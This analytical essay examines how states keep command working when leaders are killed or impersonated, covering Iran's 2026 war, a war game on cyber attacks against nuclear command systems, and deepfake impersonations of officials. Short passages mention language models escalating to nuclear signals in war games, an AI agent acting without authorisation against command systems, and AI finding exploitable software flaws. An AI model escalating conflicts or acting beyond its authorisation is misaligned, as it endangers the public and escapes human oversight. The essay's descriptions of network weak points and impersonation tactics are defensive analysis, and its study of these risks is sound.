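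Mosaic defence gets the most credit of these measures, perhaps more than it deserves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes it as a plan for the Guards' ground forces to fight as guerrillas among the population after an American invasion. No invasion came, and Iran fought mainly with long-range missiles and drones, which provincial infantry would not normally control. The named successors and standing instructions therefore probably did more than the 31 commands to keep missile launches going, although all three measures rest on the same idea.

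Iran launched about 5,156 drones, 2,181 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles between the start of the war and 10 April, according to Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, an update from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. A leaderless force could not easily have kept that up for more than five weeks. However, Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units, though harder to find and destroy, do less damage because they cannot mass their attacks.

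The political system replaced its leader quickly too. An interim council took over, and the Assembly of Experts chose Mojtaba Khamenei in early March. The law provided for a successor, but the Guards strongly influenced the choice. Senior officers reportedly pressed assembly members to pick Mojtaba and in some cases threatened them and their families.

### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026, eight weeks before the strike on Tehran, American forces removed another head of state, Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, by seizing him in a raid and flying him to the United States. Lawfare reports that cyber operations caused a blackout during the raid. The attackers in Tehran also used a cyber operation to disrupt services at the moment of the strike. Any contribution by AI to the raid on Maduro is unproven.

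The raid ended within hours, and Venezuela's forces did not fight on. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and most of the government stayed in place. The raid is therefore a poor test of whether forces can keep fighting without their leader, which was the main challenge Iran faced.

A leader's capture creates a legal problem that death does not, because a dead leader's powers pass to someone else, while a captured leader may still claim the office and could issue statements under duress. Continuity plans need a rule for when a captured leader's orders are no longer valid, and officers need to know that rule before they receive such orders.

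### The strike on Oman

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit the Omani port of Duqm. One struck housing for foreign workers, injuring one person, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oman had been carrying messages between Tehran and Washington, so Iran had good reason to spare it. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," Araghchi told Al Jazeera, as quoted in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). He said the armed forces had already been told to be careful about their targets, but that units were now "independent and somehow isolated".

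A week later President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours. He said the interim council had decided the day before that the armed forces should stop attacking those countries unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. Tag (2026), writing for Egyptian Streets, reports that Pezeshkian blamed the earlier strikes on a breakdown in command that had left the forces with a kind of "fire at will" authority. Missiles and drones were still flying towards the Gulf states as he spoke.

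On paper the council could give that order, because it had temporarily inherited the supreme leader's powers, including command of the armed forces, as Gulf News' *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue* explains. But the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, and Fortune (2026) judged that they were now picking their own targets. Plans for pre-delegation can easily miss this weakness, that officers who have received authority from one man may not accept that a committee can take it back after his death. Pezeshkian soon backtracked on his apology under criticism from conservatives, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*, which probably made the order less clear.

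Iran's explanation was also convenient, because it let the government apologise for the attacks while still benefiting from them. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) points out that Iran struck the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours of the first attack, which suggests a prepared plan. Araghchi himself had said that Iran had planned its response beforehand. The Week (2026) reported that Iran again targeted Oman in July, during another exchange of strikes with the United States. By then the leadership had had four months to correct any misunderstanding.

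Most likely, Iran's leaders had planned to hit Gulf states that host American bases, and someone lower down added Duqm or chose it from a target list that was too loosely defined. Outsiders could not tell at the time. On 4 March Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. If units were choosing their own targets, he may not have known whether his denials were true.

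### Stopping the shooting

President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. Nearly two hours later, Iranian state television broadcast the supreme leader's order to stop firing, according to CNN, cited in Parul's *US Israel Iran Ceasefire Latest Update* (2026). The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) notes that Iran warned that word would take time to reach its units. Air strikes had damaged Iran's communications, and an internet blackout was in force.

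The firing continued through the next day. Kuwait faced at least 28 drones from 8 a.m. local time, according to Arab News' *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect* (2026). That was more than two and a half hours after the broadcast. Cicurel and colleagues count 155 missiles and drones fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April after the ceasefire began, and 14 drones on 9 April.

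US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the continued fire as proof that the campaign had broken Iran's command system. He suggested that Iran find a "carrier pigeon" for its troops in remote places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will 'Stay Ready'* (2026). Cicurel and colleagues think damaged communications only partly explain the fire, because Iran also had an incentive to influence the coming talks by letting some of it continue.

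Their own figures are a reason for some caution about the carrier-pigeon theory. Iran averaged roughly 185 launches a day over the war, so 155 is close to an ordinary day's fire and seems too many to have come from a few units that hadn't heard about the ceasefire. The drop to 14 the next day shows that somebody could stop most of the force within about a day. It is unknown whether they could have stopped it sooner and chose not to. Israel also kept striking Iran for a short time after the ceasefire began, which gave Iranian units a reason to keep shooting.

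Responsibility for some later attacks was harder to establish. When Bahrain intercepted seven "Iranian" drones on 13 April, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Iraqi militias supplied by Iran were probably behind at least some of the recent attacks on Gulf countries. These groups were never fully under Tehran's command. In March, The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* cited a source close to Hezbollah who said that Iran's allies had no central command room in this war, only a "shared understanding" of the risks. Because such an understanding doesn't depend on any one leader, it survives a leader's death but also can't be cancelled with a single order.

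A day's delay in stopping most of the fire was tolerable in a non-nuclear war. It would be far more dangerous if the weapons were nuclear, or if the other side had treated the first missile after the deadline as a deliberate breach. American planning for getting a launch order out in minutes offers little help here, because a force designed to keep firing when it receives no orders will not stop until an order to stop reaches it.

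### A leader in hiding

The ceasefire order went out in Mojtaba Khamenei's name, but few people knew how much he was deciding. Reuters' *Iran's Guards seize wartime power, blunting Supreme Leader's role* (2026), published in late April, cites three people familiar with internal discussions who said he mostly legitimized decisions his generals had made. He communicated through aides from the Guards or over limited audio links. A senior Pakistani official briefed on the peace talks said Iran sometimes took two or three days to reply and seemed to have no single command structure.

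The Guards' new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, appeared to hold much of the power. On 17 April Araghchi, the foreign minister, announced that the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, was completely open to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy fired on several vessels and declared the strait closed. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) concluded that Vahidi's circle had probably taken at least temporary control of both the war and the negotiations, although some of its evidence comes from opposition media. The Guards' command system evidently worked well that day, but Araghchi lacked the authority to keep the strait open as he had promised.

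In July, *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that American and Middle Eastern officials believed Mojtaba was handling high-level decisions. Zimmt called it "very clear by now" that he was making the strategic ones. Senior figures had influence but answered to him. This differs from the April account. Both may be right, since he was recovering from severe injuries, but they also rest on different anonymous sources.

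In August Mojtaba formally appointed Vahidi and other senior commanders. He also told Ali Abdollahi, the new chief of the armed forces' general staff, to merge the staff with the headquarters that runs wartime operations and to streamline military decisions. Iran's leaders had evidently decided to recentralise some of the authority they had dispersed for the war. It is not publicly known how much authority provincial and missile commanders have had to give up.

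Mojtaba was still out of sight in early December. He had missed his father's funeral in July (Bezhan, *What Mojtaba Khamenei's Absence From Father's Funeral Reveals About New Islamic Republic*). *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that he avoids audio and video broadcasts and communicates through written messages or chosen deputies. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander whom he made secretary of the Supreme National Security Council in August, now effectively represents him on war and peace.

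Hiding is a sensible response to the methods that killed his father. A man who makes no calls, keeps no routine and meets few people gives a search program little data, and Israel has not killed him. But the officers and officials who receive his written orders cannot see or question him, and depend on a few intermediaries to report his wishes accurately. Anyone who controlled those intermediaries, whether a foreign intelligence service or a faction in Tehran, could give orders in his name.

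## Cyber attack on nuclear command: a war game with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game, played between 2018 and 2020, to test how cyber threats to NC3, the systems behind nuclear command, change what a government does in a crisis. Many teams chose to loosen control over nuclear weapons because an enemy might cut their communications, much as Iran loosened control over its missiles because it expected to lose its leaders. No publicly known cyber attack has disabled a state's nuclear command, so there are no real cases to study. The results show how people behaved in an invented crisis, with an invented cyber weapon that was probably much better than any real one.

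### One crisis, four versions

The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six people, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power called Our State. Players chose roles such as head of state, defence minister or intelligence adviser. The players themselves ranged from students to a former head of state, and many were naval officers, engineers or academics. About 71% were American, and roughly one in six had nuclear expertise.

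In scenario 1, a rival nuclear power called Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, sends in security forces and claims the region. Other State says it will defend its gains by any means, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The two countries are otherwise equal in strength.

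The game used different versions of two handouts. The team learned from one whether it had a cyber weapon that could attack Other State's NC3. The weapon had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but it was unclear how long the effect or the opportunity to attack would last. The team learned from the other handout whether Other State had the same kind of weapon against Our State. If it did, it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

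Scholars had made three competing predictions about such a situation. Fear of losing its arsenal might push a government to fire first, uncertainty might make it more cautious, or confidence in its own cyber weapon might make it more aggressive.

Each team wrote a plan and selected actions from a list of sixteen, which included nuclear alert, nuclear attack and cyber attack on the enemy's NC3. Players then answered surveys individually. No opponent responded to the plans, and choices in scenario 1 had no effect on scenario 2. Three early sessions covered only the first scenario, so 97 teams played the second.

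| Condition | Teams in scenarios 1 and 2 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear alert, scenario 2 | Attack on enemy NC3, scenario 1 | Attack on enemy NC3, scenario 2 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and vulnerable | 30 and 26 | 38% | almost 90% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Cyber weapon only | 27 and 24 | 41% | almost 90% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerable only | 30 and 23 | 28% | about 73% (pooled) | not given | just over 30% (pooled) | 0% |
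| Neither | 28 and 24 | 28% | about 73% (pooled) | not given | just over 30% (pooled) | 0% |

The pooled figures combine the two groups that had no cyber weapon. The 73% follows from the overall alert rate of 81%. The vulnerable-only teams were the least likely of the four groups to go on alert. No team in any condition used nuclear weapons in scenario 1.

The groups are small, so chance could easily produce some of these gaps, such as the difference between 41% and 28% on alert in scenario 1, which comes to about three teams. The result on nuclear use is firmer, because all of the eight or nine teams that used nuclear weapons were among the 50 that had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the gap between 21% and 11% is roughly five teams against three, so the game cannot show that also being vulnerable made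 teams with the cyber weapon less likely to use nuclear weapons.

### Confidence and fear

Teams with the cyber weapon mostly wanted it for counterforce, disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Forty-three teams in scenario 2 described counterforce in their written plans. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned physical attacks without it. One team planned to attack the enemy's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

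Many players called the cyber attack less escalatory because it was covert and the enemy might never trace it. But an enemy would probably not see it as less escalatory if its launch orders stopped working while bombs fell on its missile bases.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber attack was more dangerous than fear of one. The word "overconfidence" is a little unfair to the players, since their handout described the attack as likely to work. Teams without a cyber weapon provide better evidence: just over 30% of them planned to attack the enemy's NC3, even though, according to their handout, they had no access to it. Some may have ticked the box only because the game's form listed that action for everyone, but many made the attack central to their plans.

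Players also trusted their own weapon more than they feared the enemy's, even though the two handouts used nearly the same words. The one difference was that the handouts stated the team's own chance of success as a fact, and the enemy's chance only as the enemy's assessment. This may explain some of the gap.

Teams that were vulnerable to cyber attack and had no cyber weapon of their own were the most cautious. About 60% of their players in scenario 1, and 48% in scenario 2, said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. This counts against the common prediction that a government will fire its arsenal early for fear of losing it. But some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would launch, and a government in that position has already lost the "always" half of nuclear command, the assurance that its weapons will work when ordered.

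The greater harm from vulnerable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) came from the remedies that teams chose. Many planned to pre-delegate the decision to launch, and some planned to automate it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders", meaning retaliation that needs no further decision from the top. Another planned to move its NC3 to "an autonomous level". A third told junior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the enemy about this order.

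That last rule is more dangerous than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required signs of nuclear explosions as well as broken links to the leadership. The team's rule did not require signs of explosions, so an intruder could have started a nuclear war just by cutting communications, and so could a fault that looked like an intrusion.

The paper does not report how many teams planned to use pre-delegation or automation, either overall or by condition. The form had no box for either, so these plans appear only where teams chose to write them down. In a 2022 article posted by the Hoover Institution, Schneider wrote that vulnerable teams "often" pre-delegated and "in some cases" relied on automation or AI to launch on warning.

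Pre-delegation at least addresses the threat, because an officer who already has authority needs no message from the capital. Automation makes less sense as a response to hacking. War on the Rocks points out that hackers could also target an automated launch system, and that people would find machine learning harder to understand than an older system's fixed rules.

### What a game can show

If one country warns another not to attack and no attack comes, nobody knows whether the warning worked or no attack was ever coming. Cyber operations make this problem worse, according to War on the Rocks, because states often cannot see their rivals' capabilities or intentions. A war game lets researchers change one fact, keep everything else the same and compare the players' plans.

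That makes this game fairly good evidence that people become bolder when they have a cyber weapon they believe in, but poor evidence of how often a real cabinet would do the same. Playing both scenarios took about three hours, no opponent responded to the teams' moves, and no lives were at stake. A real head of state would have to live with the decision for longer and could ask the people who built the weapon whether they had tested it.

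The researchers deliberately made the weapon unrealistically strong. Earlier studies had found that cyber attacks rarely change how people behave in a crisis, so finding that a weak weapon had no effect would have proved little. They note that a real attack this strong is unlikely to exist unless the target's NC3 is very centralised and has few backups. The game therefore shows what people do with such a weapon once they have it, not whether anyone can get one.

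Results also varied with who was playing. At two events attended mainly by naval officers, in Norway and Argentina, all 17 teams put their nuclear forces on alert in scenario 2, compared with 9 of 16 teams in the online session. That gap is larger than the one between teams with and without the cyber weapon. Having a nuclear expert did not obviously make teams less likely to use nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, 12% of teams with an expert used them, against 9% of all teams.

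Another limitation is that the two countries in the game were evenly matched. When asked how their plans would change against a stronger or weaker enemy, at least 40% of respondents said they would do more in cyberspace. Real rivalries are often unequal, so the game may understate the temptation to use cyber operations.

Researchers can now run such games far more cheaply by letting language models play, but they would learn little about human cabinets from the results. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London with three leading models. In 95% of the games, at least one side made nuclear signals.

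### Hubs, rings and shared networks

The game treated NC3 as a single system that an attack either disabled or did not. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the layout of the network determines how much damage an attack can do, and therefore how tempting it is to launch one.

In a hub network of six command posts, one post is linked to each of the other five, which have no links to one another. Losing an outer post leaves the remaining five in contact, but losing the hub leaves all five isolated. A random fault has only a one-in-six chance of hitting the hub, but an attacker would target it deliberately. In a ring, each post is linked to two neighbours, so if any one is lost, the other five are still connected in a chain.

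A message needs at most two steps in the hub network, but it may need three in the ring, or four after a post is lost. Each step takes time and gives someone another chance to alter the message. Losing a second post could also split the ring in two.

Schneider accepts that governments have good reasons to keep nuclear command centralised, because every extra post that can order a launch might do so without authority. *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, suggests keeping the few trusted posts but connecting them by more kinds of route, such as satellites and ground radio. The posts then need strong physical and digital protection.

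The other important feature in Schneider's account is the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. During the Cold War, the few satellites that watched for missile launches did little else, and both sides knew that attacking them would look like the start of a nuclear war. A modern satellite may support both nuclear warning and conventional fighting, so an enemy that attacks it to win a conventional battle could also make the other side fear for its nuclear deterrent.

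James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist whose work Schneider draws on, thinks this could happen to either side in a war between the United States and China or Russia. Each side would have strong military reasons to attack the other's dual-use command systems. Over weeks of conventional fighting, these attacks could badly degrade nuclear command even if neither side intended to weaken it.

Combining the two features gives four kinds of network, each with a different main danger:

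- **Few hubs, separate from conventional forces.** An attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and can expect a large effect, so a deliberate first strike is most tempting.
- **Few hubs, shared with conventional forces.** Inadvertent escalation is most likely, because an attack meant for the conventional war also damages nuclear command.
- **Many small nodes, shared.** No single loss matters much, but the system is so complicated that accidents are the main worry.
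- **Many small nodes, separate.** This is the most resilient design, and also the least efficient and most expensive.

These are deductions from network theory that nobody has tested on a real nuclear force, but they explain why modernisation can make a system safer in one place and weaker in another. A modern state has many more sensors than in the 1980s, so losing one does little harm. But it increasingly sends their data to a few large processing centres, which are hubs and usually shared.

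### When officers stop trusting the screen

Schneider considers attacks on trust in data both more likely and more dangerous than attempts to disable a command centre. Changing the data may do more harm than shutting the centre down, because a shutdown is at least obvious.

Schneider's experience shows how this might work. As a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, Schneider watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When a track appeared to move south, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that time of day and that they tended to go wrong in this way. Schneider could then ignore that part of the picture and believe the rest. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that, with today's mass of merged sensors, an officer would have to believe everything or nothing.

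This is slightly at odds with the war game, in which players who doubted their systems became more careful. Schneider also says in the interview that deliberate escalation has historically led to war much more often than accidents have. The two views are compatible if the danger depends on what has already happened. Doubt may make a cabinet cautious while it still controls its weapons. The same doubt is far more dangerous once the cabinet has put its forces on alert and pre-delegated launch authority to junior officers, who have less information and nobody to ask, and who might launch because of a confusing screen.

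### Backups that fail together

The usual defence against losing a link is to add backups. Suppose a headquarters can reach a submarine by three routes, each with a 20% chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now add a 5% chance of a common-mode failure that disables all three routes. The headquarters loses contact if that happens. It also loses contact if, in the other 95% of cases, the three routes all fail separately:

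0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

The risk is now seven times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth route with the same weakness would reduce the total risk only to about 5.2%, while halving the chance of a common-mode failure would reduce it to about 3.3%. A government that can fund only one improvement should therefore usually look for weaknesses its backups share before buying another backup.

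This is hard because the 5% is the number planners are least able to measure. They can learn how often a radio fails by testing it thousands of times, but they cannot easily test for a flaw nobody has noticed, and an attacker who finds one will keep it secret. Ordinary, sensible purchasing can create shared weaknesses. Schneider mentions buying many sensors from one supplier, using the same hardware components in different weapons and relying on a single satellite navigation system.

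The remedy is to use systems that differ from one another. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends this along with redundancy, but warns that varied systems are much harder to make work together. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, proposes that if the United States cannot afford the highest standard everywhere, it should defend a "thin line" of the most vital subsystems and have dedicated teams try to break into NC3. A thin line is sensible if money is short, but attackers can then concentrate on it, so its routes need to be as different from one another as possible.

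### How hard it is to get in

Lindsay says that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 "cannot be overstated", though many warnings about hacked nuclear weapons overlook it. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, specialists in the particular weapons and command systems, and some idea of how the enemy's officers would react when their systems stopped working. It would have to rehearse without the real system, and then monitor the intrusion without being noticed.

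The best-known comparison is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It took years to prepare, and an enrichment plant is probably an easier target than a working nuclear force. Lindsay doubts that criminals or terrorists could carry out an attack on NC3 and thinks only another nuclear power would be likely to try, since the attacker would want its own deterrent to fall back on if the operation failed. Schneider agrees that command posts are the hardest targets.

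This objection is largely right, and it makes the cyber weapon in the war game look even less realistic. But a government that wrongly believes it has such a weapon can still do a good deal of damage. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber attacks on NC3 can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. Deterrence works best when both sides have roughly the same idea of how a war would go. A state that has secretly disabled its enemy's NC3 cannot reveal this, because the enemy would repair the damage. Both sides therefore stand firm, because the enemy trusts weapons that may not work and the attacker expects them to fail.

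Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous, while stressing that all of them are very unlikely. It is even more dangerous if the attacker wrongly believes the enemy's weapons won't work, a mistake the game's more aggressive teams risked making.

An intrusion can also cause alarm without any attack. A government might enter a rival's network only to check that its deterrent is in order, but sabotage begins with the same sort of break-in. A rival that discovered the intrusion could reasonably assume that sabotage would follow, particularly during a crisis.

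States have been interested in attacking nuclear command systems. During the Cold War, a programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with other methods to degrade Soviet control of both nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies and were badly frightened. According to the 2022 Hoover Institution article, Washington and Moscow have never agreed to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. The game suggests that such an agreement would be hard to keep, since 92% of the teams that were themselves vulnerable still used the weapon in scenario 2. It would also be hard to verify, because each side would have to search for intrusions that the other was hiding.

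### What AI changes

AI makes some of the work on Lindsay's list easier. By late 2026, leading models could find serious flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, while its maintainers were using models to find and fix flaws before attackers did. The three break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests show that this ability extends beyond practice targets.

Models probably help an attacker most when they can study the software and try again many times, as they can with a commercial operating system. This is much harder with a classified circuit from the 1970s that the attacker has never seen, and a model cannot easily predict what a particular duty officer will do when a communication line fails. So AI increases the risk less for the isolated core of NC3 than for the ordinary software around it, which is also the software most likely to appear in several backups at once.

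In the invented example, AI would then change the 5% chance of a common-mode failure more than the 20%. If attackers used AI to double that chance to 10%, the total risk would rise from 5.8% to about 10.7%. If defenders used it to find shared flaws first and cut the chance to 2%, the total risk would fall to about 2.8%.

Defenders start with an advantage because they have the code and the machines and can search them for flaws before anyone attacks. They may lose much of that advantage while fixing what they find. A model can suggest a fix quickly, but engineers must then show that a warning or launch system still does exactly what it did before, and strict certification takes time. Installing the fix everywhere at once also creates a new common-mode risk, because a faulty update could disable every command post together. Updating the posts in turn avoids this risk but leaves some exposed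 for longer.

Some players said one reason they used the cyber weapon was fear that their access would not last. By speeding up repair, AI would shorten that access further, which might encourage a government to use the weapon early in a crisis. Outside a crisis, the effect is probably helpful, because a government that cannot be sure its access still works has less reason to build a war plan around it.

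AI may also make people overconfident. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that developers are designing AI products to make users confident in the answers. Schneider thinks deceptive cyber attacks could then do great damage by leaving those users certain of something false. The same trust might mislead a government planning an attack. A planning tool that gave a cabinet a 90% chance of success would play the same role as the game's handout. The figure would be based on a model of an enemy system that nobody had attacked before, and ministers might not think to ask how it was produced.

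Schneider and colleagues recommend fewer central hubs and more routes between command posts, so that an attacker cannot be sure of disabling the whole system. This design would not deter an AI agent acting without authorisation, which may have no war plan to reconsider, but it would limit the damage such an agent could do. It works best against a rival state that knows about it. Governments would therefore have to reveal something about how their nuclear command survives an attack, and most of them prefer to keep that secret.

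## AI impersonation of leaders and the problem of false orders

An attacker who cannot break into a command network may still be able to phone the people who use it. Deepfakes, AI-generated audio, images or video of a real person, have made it easier to impersonate a leader, and software can clone a voice from ordinary speeches and interviews. Impostors have reached senior officials in several countries since 2022, though it is often unclear whether they used AI.

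An impostor may want a subordinate to carry out a false order, or a foreign government to reveal information or believe a lie. Forgeries can also make people doubt real orders, even when nobody believes the forgeries.

### Getting someone to act

In March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a forged video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky urging Ukrainians to surrender. Hackers put it on a Ukrainian television channel's website, and Zelensky responded with a genuine video. The forgery was crude and fooled no one, according to Fortune (2022). A more convincing one might not have had much more effect, because soldiers take orders from their own commanders, and most could have asked them whether the order was real. A convincing forgery would be more dangerous to a unit that had lost contact with its headquarters and had only public broadcasts to rely on, such as a British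 submarine whose captain was listening for Radio 4.

In spring 2025 someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, texted and called senators, governors and business leaders. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that some recipients at first took the texts for official White House requests. Some who answered calls heard a voice like hers. The impostor had apparently stolen the contacts from her personal phone. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), the impostor aroused suspicion by asking questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself, requesting a cash transfer, and using broken grammar and an unfamiliar number. The main known harm was the loss of the contact list. FBI officials did not suspect a foreign country, according to the Washington Examiner's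 *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*.

Fraudsters in Singapore have been much more successful. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) recounts a case that police described in May 2026. A businessman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to the cabinet, inviting him to a private meeting. On Zoom he met convincing fakes of the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister and several foreign dignitaries, who discussed funding linked to the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). In October, *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that scammers had posed as a company's chairman on WhatsApp and tricked its chief executive into sending $36.3 million for a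 fake acquisition. It is unclear whether they used AI.

These were ordinary crimes, but they are the closest parallel to a false order because the victims did what an apparent superior wanted. The fraudsters in the Zoom case also asked the businessman to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). The agreement may have mattered as much as the deepfaked faces, since it gave him a reason not to ask anyone else. Military officers are used to secrecy too, but most have colleagues in the room and would need other people's help to do anything drastic.

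In January 2026, Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, warned the public about callers on WeChat who posed as his secretary and then connected people to a deepfake of him, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026).

### Deceiving another government

In mid-June 2025 an unknown person posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of the five and sending one a text invitation to talk on Signal. The State Department believed the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

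The department has not explained how it discovered the scheme. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that an official told the Associated Press the attempts were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". But the sender loses almost nothing when a message fails, and a single success can be valuable. The FBI has warned that attackers can use one compromised account to reach other officials, according to Biometric Update. Those officials would then receive messages from a genuine account, not from an unfamiliar number that might raise suspicion.

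In May 2026, two Russian hoaxers, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, posed as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. They phoned Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's security adviser, and his Estonian counterpart. Matulionis knows Umerov personally but was still "almost certain" that he was speaking to him, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. He suspects that the hoaxers used AI to clone Umerov's voice.

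Matulionis talked about stray Ukrainian drones and Lithuania's plans to strengthen its air defences, though he says he disclosed nothing secret. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* reports that Lithuanian officials checked with Kyiv after the conversation. The hoaxers published their recording on 1 July.

Days later it emerged that the pranksters had also fooled Thanos Dokos, the Greek prime minister's national security adviser, this time on live video. A Ukrainian drone had recently turned up off the Greek island of Lefkada, and the caller posing as Umerov suggested it could happen again. Dokos replied that Greece would have elections in a few months and that its reaction to another incident "would be very strong", according to To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*. A Russian intelligence officer could have used such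 a call to learn how Greece would respond to a provocation, or to make Greek officials believe that Ukraine was planning one.

The impostors had the right names, addresses and official letterheads. Papafotis (2026) reports in *Ντόκος για τη ρωσική παγίδα* that Dokos became suspicious only near the end, when they kept asking about matters on which Greece had already given Kyiv its position. He then contacted Umerov's office, which exposed the hoax. The government said he had disclosed nothing classified, but opposition parties demanded his dismissal.

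The prime minister's office blamed "highly advanced" AI, but according to Moysiadis (2026), in *Θάνος Ντόκος*, the hoaxers said they had used make-up, a Gmail address and Zoom. Neither side is neutral, since a government embarrassed by a security failure would rather blame a sophisticated attack than an unchecked email, and the hoaxers enjoy making officials look foolish. The difference matters for defence because software that looks for signs of AI isn't designed to flag a man in make-up.

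Hoaxers can impersonate leaders without AI, which mostly helps with the mimicry that used to require talent. Walker (2022), in *Playing Telephone*, lists about 20 successful hoax calls to prominent politicians and officials, going back to two Miami radio presenters who reached Hugo Chávez by posing as Fidel Castro and then reached Castro by posing as Chávez. In March 2022, someone posing as a Ukrainian embassy aide emailed a British government department, which forwarded the request to the Ministry of Defence, and the defence secretary ended up talking to an impostor. Walker thinks leaders overestimate how well they know one another from summits and may miss a slightly wrong voice. Karatrantos (2026), in *Tabula rasa*, credits the success of the pair behind the 2022 call less to a perfect deepfake than to social engineering, the manipulation of people into lowering their guard.

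### Making real orders doubtful

Iran's ceasefire order in April 2026 went out on state television, and Iranian units could not easily confirm it. If Israel had broadcast two forged ceasefire orders in the preceding weeks, a missile commander who heard the real one would have had good reason to keep firing until someone he trusted confirmed it. In this hypothetical, the forgeries would not have to be convincing, because the commander would only have to know that they were circulating to doubt the real order.

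Politicians can use the same doubt for their own purposes. After a video caused a political scandal in Cyprus, the public argued about whether it was a deepfake, while the presidential palace called the affair hybrid warfare. Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm, has since confirmed its involvement, and investigators have about thirty hours of unedited material, according to EDMO. A general who dislikes an order could likewise claim he thought it was fake, and this would be hard to disprove.

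### Coded orders and ordinary conversations

Formal military orders are much harder to forge than any of these calls. A perfect imitation of the president's voice, for example, would not be enough to forge a nuclear order, which needs valid codes. Anyone can record hours of a leader's voice, but the codes are secret and the military can change them. The order must also have the right format and arrive by an expected route, so a forger has to know the procedure and get into the network as well.

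Leaders do most of their consulting without any of this protection. The Trump administration uses Signal extensively, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. In March 2025, officials including Rubio, the vice president and the defence secretary used a Signal group to discuss plans to strike targets in Yemen, and the national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to it. The app's encryption had not failed. It keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it cannot show that the person using an account is who they seem to be or should be in the group.

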